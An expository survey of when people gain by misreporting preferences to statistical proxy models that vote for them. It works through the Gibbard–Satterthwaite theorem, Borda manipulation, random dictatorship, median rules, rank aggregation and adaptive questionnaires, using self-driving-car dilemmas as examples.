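# Strategic misreporting when learned models vote on people's behalf

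## How a model comes to vote for a person, and what counts as misreporting

Some decisions come up too often or too fast to hold a vote on each one. One proposed solution is to ask people a limited set of questions in advance, fit a statistical model of each person's preferences to their answers, and let the models vote on new cases. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. The early systems dealt with crash dilemmas for self-driving cars and the allocation of donated food. Each person who answers the questions is a participant, and the model fitted to their answers, which votes in their place, is their proxy model.

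A participant who understands this may see a reason to answer falsely. False answers produce a different proxy, which might bring the decisions closer to what the participant really wants. Whether that works depends on the step that turns answers into a model and on the aggregation rule, which turns many votes or many fitted models into one decision. Either can create an incentive to misreport even when the other does not.

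### From answers to votes

First, the system collects each participant's answers to questions, usually pairwise comparisons, which show two options and ask which is better. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) suggests a few dozen per person, and Kahng and colleagues collected about 100. Next, the system fits a model to each participant's answers. The model covers every possible option, including those nobody has yet described. Finally, when a real case arrives, these proxy models vote on it and the aggregation rule produces the decision.

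Take a car whose brakes have failed and which can save only one of two groups of people. Two numbers, or features, describe each group: how many lives the car would save, and the average age of those people in decades. (Noothigattu and colleagues also list gender, health and even species.) The usual model gives each option a linear score:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{lives}} \times \text{lives} + w_{\text{age}} \times \text{age}$$

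The list of weights is the participant's preference vector, and the participant prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose a participant called Ana has weights of 1 and −0.35, so each extra life adds 1 to an option's score and each extra decade of age subtracts 0.35. The system sets the weight on lives at 1 and estimates the penalty per decade, *r*, from three questions.

| The car can save | or | Ana chooses | What follows |
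|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people aged 50 | 1 person aged 20 | the one | 1 − 3*r* < 0, so *r* > 1/3 |
| 3 people aged 40 | 1 person aged 20 | the three | 2 − 2*r* > 0, so *r* < 1 |
| 3 people aged 60 | 2 people aged 40 | the three | 1 − 2*r* > 0, so *r* < 1/2 |

Three answers have narrowed *r* to between 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose the next case sets two people aged 70 against one aged 30. The pair has one more life but is four decades older, so its lead is 1 − 4*r*, which is negative for every *r* in the range. The proxy can therefore vote for the 30-year-old without asking Ana.

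Other cases are less clear. With three people aged 70 against one aged 20, the lead of the three is 2 − 5*r*, which changes sign at 0.4, inside the range. A proxy that takes the middle of the range, about 0.42, votes for the 20-year-old. Ana's *r* is 0.35, so she would save the three, and her proxy votes against her even though she answered every question honestly.

Setting the weight on lives at 1 was harmless because multiplying a preference vector by a positive number changes none of its owner's choices. Weights of 10 and −3.5 make every score ten times larger but leave every ranking the same. Comparisons can therefore reveal the vector's direction (the rate at which Ana trades lives against age) but not its length. Length matters when vectors are averaged. Averaging Ana's (1, −0.35) with the (1, 0) of a person who ignores age gives an *r* of 0.175. If she submits (10, −3.5) instead, *r*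 rises to about 0.32, although both of her vectors represent the same preferences. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prevent this by scaling every reported vector to length 1. A participant who wants to exaggerate then has to change the vector's direction by raising one weight relative to the others.

When people answer with some randomness, scaling up the vector makes their answers more consistent without changing which option they favour. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which studies people rating the behaviour of AI systems, uses a standard model in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its lead in score. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance. Multiplying the vector by ten raises the lead to 2 and the chance to 88 per cent.

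Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, apply these stages to a group that votes round after round while some members are missing. Each member approves any option whose linear score clears a personal threshold. The system fits the weights and threshold to the member's past approvals, and the resulting delegate votes only when the member is absent. In simulations with 20 voters and 50 rounds, delegates kept the fairness measures fairly stable until voters were missing more than half the time. The simulated voters made random errors but never lied, so the results don't show how the design handles strategic voting. Because the training answers are themselves ballots, a false approval would influence both the current decision and the delegate's later votes. Other designs drop the linear formula. *Large Language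 Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines whether language models can act as "digital twins" of Brazilian citizens and predict their views on proposals they had not rated.

### What the participant wants

The standard assumption is that participants want good outcomes and don't care whether the model represents them accurately. Ana would therefore prefer a distorted proxy if it got her better decisions from the car. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their raters care how the finished system behaves, and the estimate of anyone's preferences matters to them only because it affects that behavior.

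"Better decisions" needs a measure, because one set of answers governs many cases and a lie may improve the decision in some while worsening it in others. The same problem arises in votes on several yes-or-no issues at once. In *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012), a voter manipulates by reporting a false set of positions that brings the collective positions "closer" to her own, and the analyst chooses what "closer" means. Feffer and colleagues define a participant's payoff as the share of decisions that match the participant's real preferences. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, that share depends only on the angle between the participant's real preference vector and the vector the car uses. The two vectors agree on three quarters of cases at 45 degrees and on half at 90 degrees.

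Training a proxy differs from casting a ballot in this respect. Suppose everyone's weight on lives is 1 and the car uses the average of the reported values of *r*. Two other participants report 0.1 and 0.15. If Ana truthfully reports 0.35, the average is 0.2, and the car will save two people aged 70 over one aged 30, which she thinks is wrong. If she reports 0.8, the average is exactly 0.35, and the car decides every future case as she would.

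On a single ballot about those two groups, Ana could have exaggerated as much as she liked, but with a proxy she can overshoot. A report of 2 pushes the average to 0.75, and the car now sacrifices three people aged 70 to save one aged 20. If she had told the truth, it would have decided that case her way. To stop at 0.8, she would have to know what the others reported. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that incentives to manipulate may shrink when voters lack full information about each other's preferences. Ana also has to answer before the cases exist, so she can only guess what they will be. A careless exaggeration might still benefit her if most of them turn out to be like the 30-year-old's.

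### When a procedure is strategyproof

A misreport is an answer that differs from the participant's real preference and that the participant gives in order to change the outcome. A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the notation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, somewhat simplified, let $J_i$ be participant *i*'s expected benefit from the final system, $D_i^*$ the answers that follow from *i*'s real preference vector, $\tilde{D}_i$ the answers that follow from some false one, and $D_{-i}$ everybody else's answers. Then the procedure is strategyproof if, for every participant, every false vector and every $D_{-i}$,

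$$\mathbb{E}[J_i(D_i^*, D_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}[J_i(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})]$$

This standard is demanding because a procedure fails it if even one participant could gain by lying in one contrived situation. Theorems from the 1970s show that, in general, every reasonable voting rule fails it. So if Ana learns that a procedure is not strategyproof, she knows only that someone could sometimes gain by lying, not whether she could or how to find a lie that would work.

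A procedure is approximately strategyproof if the gain from misreporting never exceeds a stated small amount ε, which means subtracting ε from the right-hand side of the condition above. If the benefit is the share of cases decided a participant's way, an ε of 0.01 means that no participant can gain more than one extra case in a hundred by lying. Whether that is small enough to keep people honest depends on how much trouble lying is.

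A stricter definition, group-strategyproofness, requires that no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. Feffer and colleagues cite a known result that taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by misreporting alone, but not group-strategyproof. The difference has some practical importance for proxy voting, because people who share an interest can agree on their answers before any of them fills in the questionnaire.

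### Ways to mislead a proxy

Overstating a weight is the misreport from Ana's example with the average, and it needs no learning step. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives a version with plain ratings. An evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can rate it 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. If the rule takes the median, the result is 6 either way. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a rater gains a great deal of influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

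But Ana can't enter 0.8 directly, because the questionnaire consists of pairwise comparisons. To overstate the weight, she has to answer each question as a person with an *r* of 0.8 would. This changes one of her three answers, so she now picks the two 40-year-olds over the three 60-year-olds.

A reversed answer has to be consistent with the voter's other answers. If Ana had instead reversed her choice between three 40-year-olds and one 20-year-old, that answer would have implied an *r* above 1, while her honest answer about the 60-year-olds implies an *r* below 1/2. No value satisfies both, and a statistical fit would treat the contradiction as noise. In *Lie on the Fly* (2019), a study of voters who answer a series of queries, the manipulator avoids such contradictions by keeping a single false preference order that could have generated all the answers so far. Each lie then limits what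 the voter can plausibly say next.

A person can withhold information without giving a false answer. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two team members who each choose how much to reveal to an AI representative. The AI starts with a guess about people in general, and its estimate of a member's preference moves toward the truth as the member reveals more. The team's decision is the average of the two estimates. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their real preference, plus a penalty for communicating that becomes infinite at full disclosure. At equilibrium, where neither member can gain by changing only their own choice, both members withhold some information.

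How much members hold back depends on whom they are paired with. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, the formulas imply that two members who are both 3 units from the prior on the same side each reveal two thirds of the full amount, because each relies on the other's effort. The decision lands at 2, although both wanted 3. If they are 3 units out on opposite sides, each reveals eight ninths, and the decision lands at the midpoint, where full honesty would have put it. In these examples, holding back changes the decision only when the members agree.

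In this model, a member may keep quiet to move the decision closer to what they want, as well as to avoid the cost of disclosure. Suppose the prior is 5, one member wants 3, and the other wants 0 and has revealed it fully. If the first member discloses their preference, the decision is 1.5. If they stay silent, their representative remains at 5 and the decision is 2.5, which is much closer to 3, so silence has the effect of an exaggeration. A guarantee of strategyproofness as defined above does not cover this, because the definition compares only true and false answers to a fixed list of questions.

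Unlike the other misreports, the correcting misreport is a false answer that a participant gives only to make the proxy model represent its owner more accurately. Ben, a second participant, puts children first and otherwise counts only the number of people, so the difference between 40 and 80 doesn't matter to him. Asked to choose between two people aged 50 and one child aged 10, he honestly picks the child, which implies an *r* above 1/4. His proxy will then save one person aged 40 over two aged 80, which Ben would never do. The linear score is a misspecified model of him, meaning its form cannot express his real preferences however many questions he answers. If he expects the car to meet mostly adults, he does better to answer falsely and pick the two 50-year-olds. That brings *r* below 1/4, which makes the proxy right about the 80-year-olds but wrong about the child.

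*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes the same temptation on online platforms, where a user who fits none of the types a platform can model may gain by posing as one of them. *The Model Selection Curse* (2018) likewise asks how users should report their characteristics to an algorithm that aims only to predict what is best for them. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis. They assume that every rater's real preferences are linear and define a lie as answering from a false vector rather than flipping single answers, to avoid confusing manipulation with what they call "post hoc noise correction".

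Ben would gain by lying to his proxy even if he were the only participant and the aggregation rule always adopted the proxy's vote, so his problem doesn't come from other voters.

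## 1973 to 1980: why most voting rules reward misreporting, and which do not

Ana gained by overstating her weight on age because the car averaged it with two other voters' lower weights. Between 1973 and 1980, researchers studying ordinary elections largely worked out which voting rules give people this kind of reason to lie. To apply their results to proxies, we assume for now that every proxy model copies its owner's preferences perfectly, so any gain from lying has to come from the aggregation rule.

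### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved the central result about rules that take a ranking from every voter and return a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or manipulable, meaning that it is not strategyproof.

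The smallest case, with two voters and three options, shows why. We write ABC for the ranking that puts A first and C last, and suppose that each option can win and that neither voter can ever gain by lying.

1. If both voters rank the same option first, it wins. Some pair of ballots makes B win, for example. Let the voters switch, one at a time, to ballots with B on top. B has to keep winning, because otherwise a voter whose favourite is B could get it back by submitting the old ballot.
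2. Now let Voter 1 report ABC and Voter 2 report BAC. C cannot win, because Voter 1 could then put B first and get B, which she prefers to C. So the winner is A or B. Suppose it is A. (If it is B, the same argument works with the voters exchanged.)
3. Let Voter 2 change his ballot to BCA. B cannot win now, or a voter who really held BAC would gain by submitting BCA. C cannot win either, because Voter 1 could again secure B. So A still wins, although Voter 2 ranks it last. No other ballot from Voter 2 can change that, since any change would be an improvement for a person who ranks A last. Nor does it matter how Voter 1 orders B and C, because she could always submit ABC. A therefore wins whenever Voter 1 ranks it first.
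4. Repeat the argument with C as Voter 1's favourite and B as Voter 2's. Either Voter 1 gets C whenever she ranks it first, or Voter 2 gets B whenever he ranks it first. But Voter 2 has no such power over B, because A wins whenever Voter 1 puts A on top. So Voter 1 can secure C, and by the same reasoning she can secure B. She is a dictator.

The last step requires the third option. With only A and B, Voter 1 and Voter 2 might each be able to secure A whenever they want it, and neither would be a dictator.

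Gibbard's own proof covers more than ranked ballots. It applies to game forms, which are procedures where each person chooses an action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. He showed that only trivial game forms guarantee that everyone, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best regardless of what the others do. A questionnaire made of pairwise comparisons is also a game form, so the theorem still applies when questions replace ballots. It might not apply if people's possible preferences are limited, because the proof depends on voters being free to hold any ranking. The linear score from the car example is one such limit.

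### How to manipulate the Borda count

The Borda count gives each option points for its position in every ranking and picks the option with the highest total. With four options, a first place gets 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose two voters rank the options A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 8 points to 7.

The third voter can do better by reporting B, C, D, A. B's score stays the same, because the voter was already giving B the maximum, but A loses 2 points.

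| What the voters report | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three report honestly | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | A |
| The third reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The first two also lie, reporting A, C, D, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | A and C tie |

In the last row, the first two voters anticipate the trick and misreport their own rankings in response. C, which everyone truly ranks below both A and B, now ties for first place. Nisarg Shah uses the same manipulation in his lecture slides, with A and B swapped, followed by the reply attributed to Borda that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

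Voting theorists call this tactic burying. A voter buries a strong rival by ranking it below its true place in their preferences, so that an option they like more can beat it. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) estimated how often a coalition could profit from lying under eight rules, using randomly placed voters, random utilities and Americans' survey ratings of politicians. Borda was among the four most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was the Hare system, also known as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and is immune to burying.

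The third voter needed to know how the others would vote, but with that knowledge, the lie is easy to find. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe a procedure from 1989 that works for Borda and many other rules. The voter ranks the option they want to win first, then fills each later place with any option that can go there without overtaking the first. If no remaining option can fill a place, no ballot would have made the first option win.

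Conitzer and Walsh also explain why such lies are a problem even if everyone tells them. Voters who know less cast less effective votes, people waste effort on tactics, and nobody learns how popular the losing options really were. The last problem would be worse for a proxy system, which keeps using the false answers on new cases. Kahng and colleagues nevertheless favoured Borda for virtual democracy because it tolerates errors in the predicted votes, but tolerating accidental errors does not protect against a participant who introduces them deliberately.

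### Majority choice between two options

When only two options can win, majority voting is strategyproof, because a ballot for the option a voter likes less can change the result only by making that option win.

This is useful for proxies because every case put to Ana's car had just two groups in it. Suppose the car lets the three proxies vote on each case instead of averaging their weights. If Ana overstates her penalty per decade of age, *r*, her proxy will vote differently in some cases, each time against what she wants. Each changed vote either leaves the decision the same or switches it to the one she doesn't want. Because this holds for each case separately, overstating *r* can't help her overall, whichever cases come up. When the car has to choose between two people aged 70 and one aged 30, the proxies with an *r* of 0.1 and 0.15 outvote hers, whatever she reports.

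This protection doesn't hold when a case has three groups. Splitting the choice into two rounds, with the winner of the first pair facing the third group, doesn't restore it. A voter may want to back the worse group in the first round because it will be easier to beat in the second. The two rounds together still pick one option out of three, so the theorem applies to them.

### Drawing lots

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether adding chance to a voting rule could remove the incentive to misreport. In these schemes the ballots determine each option's probability of winning, and a random draw picks the winner. Whether a voter gains from lying can then depend on how strongly they prefer one option to another. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who ranks A, B, C and compares a certain win for B with a coin toss between A and C. If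 A is worth 3 to the voter and C is worth 0, the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the voter prefers B if it is worth 2 and the coin toss if B is worth 1. Gibbard called a scheme strategyproof only if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the voter's ranking.

Some voting schemes do not reward misreporting. One is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and picks its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A footnote in Gibbard's paper quotes a third from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which each voter gets several lottery tickets for their first choice, fewer for their second, and so on.

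In the Borda example, the third voter's lie hurts that voter if the winner is instead drawn by lottery, with one ticket for each Borda point. With honest ballots, A has 8 of the 18 tickets, B has 7 and C has 3. When the third voter reports B, C, D, A, B still has 7, while A drops to 6, C rises to 4 and D gets 1. The lie has moved two tickets from the voter's second choice to the two options the voter likes least. Under the ordinary Borda count, the lie worked because taking points from A left B with the highest total. In the lottery, B's chance of winning stays at 7 in 18.

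Gibbard proved that under a strategyproof scheme, when a voter swaps two neighbouring options on a ballot, winning probability can move only between those two, and not away from the one that moved up. From this he derived his main theorem, that every strategyproof scheme amounts to a lottery over rules in which either one voter's ballot decides the outcome or only two options can win.

He described such lotteries as "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions. The ticket scheme gives C one chance in six, although every voter ranks it below both A and B. When there are at least three options, random dictatorship is the only one of these lotteries that rules out such results, though voters need not have equal chances of being drawn. In the example it picks A two times in three and B one time in three.

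Even random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose one voter values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each voter an expected value of 0.5 and never selects the middle option, which would give both 0.9. Gibbard showed that if a strategyproof scheme never leaves such an improvement available, it must have a single, permanent dictator.

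The other common objection is that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that using less chance doesn't help, because any scheme that respects unanimity and keeps chance within a limit is either manipulable or dictatorial. Conitzer and Walsh judge random dictatorship less harshly than Gibbard does, and think that drawing a dictator is perhaps "not entirely unreasonable".

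The objection is weaker for proxies in one respect, because they vote so often. If a system with 100 participants drew a proxy at random for each case, each person's proxy would settle about one case in a hundred, and over thousands of cases luck would largely even out. Ana would have no reason to exaggerate, since her proxy would count only when it decided alone, and then she would want it to be accurate. Ben would still want to correct his. But if 99 participants agreed and one did not, the dissenter's view would still prevail in about one case in a hundred. A food charity might accept this more readily than the maker of a self-driving car that has to choose whom to save.

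### Medians on a single scale

Another way to remove the incentive to misreport is to restrict the preferences voters can have. Suppose the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and each voter has a favourite point, or peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the rule picks the median of the reported peaks, nobody can gain by misreporting.

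Suppose five voters want 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The mean is 5 and the median is 4. If the voter who wants 6 reports 10, the mean rises to 5.8, much closer to what that voter wants. The median stays at 4, because that voter's report was already above it. This voter can move the median only by reporting a number below 4. A report of 0, for example, would lower the median to 3, which is worse for the voter. Similarly, voters below the median can only move it up, further from what they want, and the voter at 4 already has the ideal result.

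Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every strategyproof rule in which voters report only their peaks, all voters count equally, and no other result could make some voters better off without making others worse off. These rules all take a median, but the designer may first add some fixed ballots. Adding two fixed ballots at 8 to the five above gives 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 10, with a median of 6. This lets the designer raise the result without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. The voter at 4 would prefer a lower result, but reporting 0 would leave it at 6.

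The penalty *r* in the car example is a single number, so the median should work for it if the participants' preferences over *r* are single-peaked, which they are if everyone's real preferences follow the linear score. Each case has a tipping value of *r* at which the car's choice flips. For two people aged 70 against one aged 30, it is 0.25. If the car uses 0.15 and Ana's real value is 0.35, she disagrees with its choice in the cases whose tipping values lie between the two. Lowering the car's value to 0.1 adds to those cases and removes none. So the further the car's *r* moves from Ana's in one direction, the more decisions go against her, regardless of which cases come up. The median of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.35 is 0.15, and it stays there if Ana reports 0.8, the lie that got her exactly 0.35 under averaging. Using the median *r* also gives the same decisions as letting the three proxies vote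 on each pair, because a majority of the three values always falls on the same side of a tipping value as the median.

Ana might well prefer the average even if she had to report honestly. It would give 0.2, which is closer to her value, because an average depends on how far above the others she is. The median depends only on her being above them, which is also why exaggerating doesn't change it.

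The guarantee depends on voters having single-peaked preferences, which a designer cannot impose. A participant who wants a car either to ignore age or to follow it strictly, and dislikes anything in between, has two peaks. Conitzer and Walsh point out that discarding ballots that aren't single-peaked would just force those voters to misreport. When several weights vary together, the options no longer lie on a single line, so medians of whole preference vectors need separate proofs.

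### When the outcome is a whole ranking

Gibbard and Satterthwaite considered rules that return one winner. A proxy with a linear score can rank every option, so a system could combine the proxies' rankings into a collective ranking. A ranking leaves more room for compromise than a single winner does. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studied whether this makes a strategyproof rule possible.

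Whether a rule rewards misreporting depends on which collective rankings voters prefer. Lederer assumes that voters prefer a collective ranking that disagrees with their own on fewer pairs of options, a count called the Kemeny distance. He then adds two modest requirements, that a rule treat all voters alike and that it place one option above another whenever every voter does. No rule that meets both is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

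The proof relies on a computer. With two voters and five options, there are 14,400 possible pairs of ballots, and a voting rule must assign each pair one of 120 collective rankings. Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that nothing satisfies it. He did the same for four voters and four options, then extended both results by hand to larger numbers. A human-readable version of the five-option proof takes more than 20 pages, so he also used Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, to check the whole theorem.

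The impossibility does not cover every case. With three options or fewer, strategyproof rules exist, including the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings. Suitable rules, found by computer, also exist for four options with three or five voters. For five or more options and an odd number of voters, Lederer had to strengthen his second requirement so that one option must rank above another whenever all voters but one prefer it. Common rules all satisfy this in large groups, so having an odd number of participants does little to avoid the impossibility.

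His example of a manipulation depends on the assumption that voters prefer whichever result disagrees with their own ranking on fewer pairs of options. Five voters rank four options as ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the Kemeny rule returns DABC. The fourth voter's true ranking, BCDA, disagrees with this result on four pairs. By reporting CBDA instead, the voter changes the result to CDAB, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three. But B, the voter's favourite, falls from third place to last, so a voter who cares mainly about their favourite would not consider this a gain.

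Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by lying in the worst case. He divided the number of pairs of options on which the voter agrees with the result after lying by the number before. With ten options, which form 45 pairs, a voter under the Kemeny rule can go from agreeing on one pair to agreeing on at least 35. For Borda and similar scoring rules the ratio has no upper limit, because a voter who agreed on no pairs can come to agree on some. These results sound worse than they are, because in many of Lederer's constructions the liar gains only one pair. His example of a large gain under rules like Borda has one voter for every possible ranking, which means about 3.6 million voters with ten options. A rule he calls Minimal Compromise, which orders options by the worst place any voter gives them, limits the ratio to 8. However, it lets any one voter put an option last, or tied for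 last, by ranking it last.

Whether this matters for proxies depends first on how the system uses the ranking. If it uses only the top option, participants care about which option comes first, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already applies. Lederer's result matters where people use the whole list, as in his examples of recommendations and a hiring committee's ranking of applicants. He leaves open whether a good strategyproof rule exists for voters who care about the whole list but give some places more weight than others.

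Whether the impossibility applies also depends on how many features the proxies use. The theorem assumes that voters can hold any possible ranking, and four options have 24. If the proxies differ only in *r*, each of the six pairs of options can switch order at most once as *r* rises, so at most seven of those rankings can occur. The number of pairs on which Ana disagrees with the car then never falls as the car's *r* moves away from hers, and using the median *r* to rank the options satisfies all of Lederer's requirements. With three features and weights of any sign, four options can appear in all 24 orders if their features differ enough, and the impossibility applies again for those options.

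## 2002 to 2011: what the order of questions and knowledge of other voters add

The theorems of the 1970s concern votes in which everyone submits a complete ballot without seeing the others. A system that trains proxies may choose each question based on the answers it already has. This saves people time, but it also lets them infer something about other people's answers from the questions they get.

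### How a question can give away someone else's answer

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Vote Elicitation* showed that asking for only part of each voter's preferences can create a reason to lie that a full ballot does not. Their standard of honesty is weaker than strategyproofness. It requires only that honest voting be an equilibrium, meaning that a voter who expects everyone else to be honest cannot gain, on average, by lying.

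Their example is an approval vote, in which voters approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. A random draw breaks ties. There are two voters and three options, A, B and C. Voter 1 is equally likely to approve B and C or to approve A and B, and voter 2 knows these odds. Voter 2 values A at 1, B at 0.75 and C at 0. An honest voter approves everything worth at least 0.5, so his honest vote is to approve A and B. The only lie that might help him is to approve only A.

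| Voter 1 approves | Voter 2 honestly approves A and B | Voter 2 approves only A |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B wins, worth 0.75 to him | All three tie, worth 0.58 |
| A and B | A and B tie, worth 0.875 | A wins, worth 1 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On a full ballot, Voter 2 has to choose a column without knowing which row he is in. He votes honestly because that gives him 13/16 on average, slightly more than the 19/24 he would average with the lie.

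Suppose an organiser asks about one option at a time and stops once the result is certain. She first asks Voter 1 about A.

- If Voter 1 rejects A, it can get at most one approval. The organiser asks Voter 1 about B, then Voter 2 about B and C. B now has two approvals and nothing can match it, so she stops after four questions without asking Voter 2 about A.
- If Voter 1 approves A, Voter 2's opinion of A matters. The organiser asks him about A, then Voter 1 about B, Voter 2 about B and Voter 1 about C, which makes five questions.

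No other order finishes faster on average. But Voter 2 can now work out from his first question which row he is in. If the question is about B, Voter 1 has rejected A, and Voter 2 does best by answering honestly. If it is about A, Voter 1 has approved A, so when the organiser later asks Voter 2 about B, he says he disapproves of it and A wins outright. Honest voting is no longer an equilibrium, even though the organiser never disclosed either voter's answers.

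Collecting whole ballots one voter at a time can cause the same problem. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a voter values A at 1, B at 0.25 and C at 0, and would honestly approve only A. The organiser stops collecting ballots once the result is settled. If this voter learns that two others have already voted, she can deduce that C is ahead and only B can catch up. She therefore approves B as well, which turns a certain win for C into a tie. Hiding each voter's place in the queue would solve this, but voters could get a clue from when the organiser contacts them. Conitzer and Sandholm used approval voting because it is simple, and they note in the extended version that similar problems arise under any reasonable rule.

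### Questionnaires that adapt to the participant or to the crowd

The remedy for schemes that ask one question at a time is a restriction that Conitzer and Sandholm call "nondivulging". The next question to a voter may depend only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other voters' answers may determine whether that question is asked, but not its content. If voters also learn nothing beyond their own questions and their order, the scheme has the same equilibria as a full ballot.

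The proof assumes a voter who knows how the scheme works, and so knows in advance the first question and which question would follow each possible answer. The voter can therefore decide on every reply before the questioning starts. This plan amounts to a complete ballot, and no later question gives the voter a reason to revise it.

In the two-voter example, the organiser can meet this condition without extra questions by always asking Voter 2 about B, then C, then A. If she questions Voter 1 about A and B beforehand, she still needs only four questions when Voter 1 rejects A and five when Voter 1 approves it. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the restriction can make questioning less efficient in other cases.

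A questionnaire that adapts to the participant's own answers satisfies the restriction. The system can use Ana's answers to narrow down *r*, her penalty per decade of age, because she already knows what she answered. But a questionnaire that adapts to other participants can reveal information about their answers. Suppose the car averages everyone's *r*, and each new participant's first question tests a value near the average so far. If the other two participants reported 0.1 and 0.15, Ana's first question might set two people aged 90 against one aged 10, a choice that flips at an *r* of 0.125. If she knows how the system picks its questions, she can work out the others' average and no longer has to guess that 0.8 is the right exaggeration.

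If the car used the median, she would learn just as much from the same question but could not profit from it. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Preference elicitation/iterative mechanisms*, give the general result that if a procedure is strategyproof when everyone reports at once, splitting it into questions never gives people a reason to regret honesty, provided the others follow the honest strategy too.

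That proviso matters because people who can observe each other's answers can also threaten each other. In Conitzer's example, a seller auctions two items to two bidders at the same time, with rising bids. Each bidder values their favourite item at 30 and the other at 20, and their favourites differ. If both bid honestly, each gets their favourite for about 20 and makes a profit of about 10. But each can instead bid 1 on the item they like less and threaten to compete for both if the other does anything else, which gives each a profit of 19. Participants training proxies could make such threats only if they could follow each other's answers as they came in, which a designer can usually prevent.

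The equivalence with a full ballot also assumes that the organiser asks enough questions to reach the result full ballots would have given. A proxy model has to estimate the preferences nobody asked about, and errors in that estimate can create further incentives to misreport.

Piecemeal questioning also makes some lies harder to carry out. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, proved that under some voting rules a manipulation is easy to compute if the liar can change a whole ballot, but computationally intractable if the liar can change only part of it. A participant who has already answered half the questions honestly can change only the rest of the ballot.

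*Lie on the Fly* measured how often voters benefit from such lies, using the Borda count and preferences from four real-world data sets. Before each question, the organiser announces which options can still win. A voter who ranks A, B, C and learns that A can no longer win may claim to prefer B to A to help B beat C. In the simulations, manipulation occurred in a low percentage of settings and had little effect on the final result. Avoiding exploitable questions where possible reduced manipulation further, but the organiser had to ask more questions. These results are reassuring because the simulated voters had more information than most participants in a proxy system would. However, they lied only when the lie could not backfire, and less cautious people would lie more often.

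### What a manipulator has to know

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied how much a voter must know before lying becomes safe. They describe the voter's knowledge as a set of possible combinations of the other ballots, including the actual one. A dominating manipulation is a false ballot that gives the voter a better result than honesty in at least one of those combinations and a worse result in none.

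A voter who knows every other ballot has only one combination of ballots to consider, so any lie that works is a dominating manipulation, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. At the other extreme, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no dominating manipulation under many common rules. In between, a voter may know most of the comparisons in each ballot but not all.

In the table, "easy" means a computer can quickly determine whether a dominating manipulation exists. "Hard" means the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows.

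| Rule | Voter knows every other ballot | A few comparisons are missing from each ballot | Voter knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) and veto (fewest last places) | Easy | Easy | None exists if there are enough other voters |
| Borda | Easy | Hard | None exists |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins), maximin (mildest worst defeat) and knockout contests | Easy | Hard | None exists |
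| Ranked pairs (accepts the largest majorities first) | Hard | Hard | None exists |
| Hare, or instant runoff | Hard | Hard | No result |

For plurality and veto, "enough" means at least 6(*m* − 2) other voters, where *m* is the number of options, so five options require 18. For Borda and maximin, the problem is hard even if each ballot is missing at most four comparisons.

What the voter learns also matters. Under most rules, a voter who knows only who is currently winning has no dominating manipulation. A voter who knows the current scores often has one, because if their favourite is too far behind, they can switch to a less preferred option that still has a chance. An organiser could therefore announce the leader fairly safely, but not the running totals.

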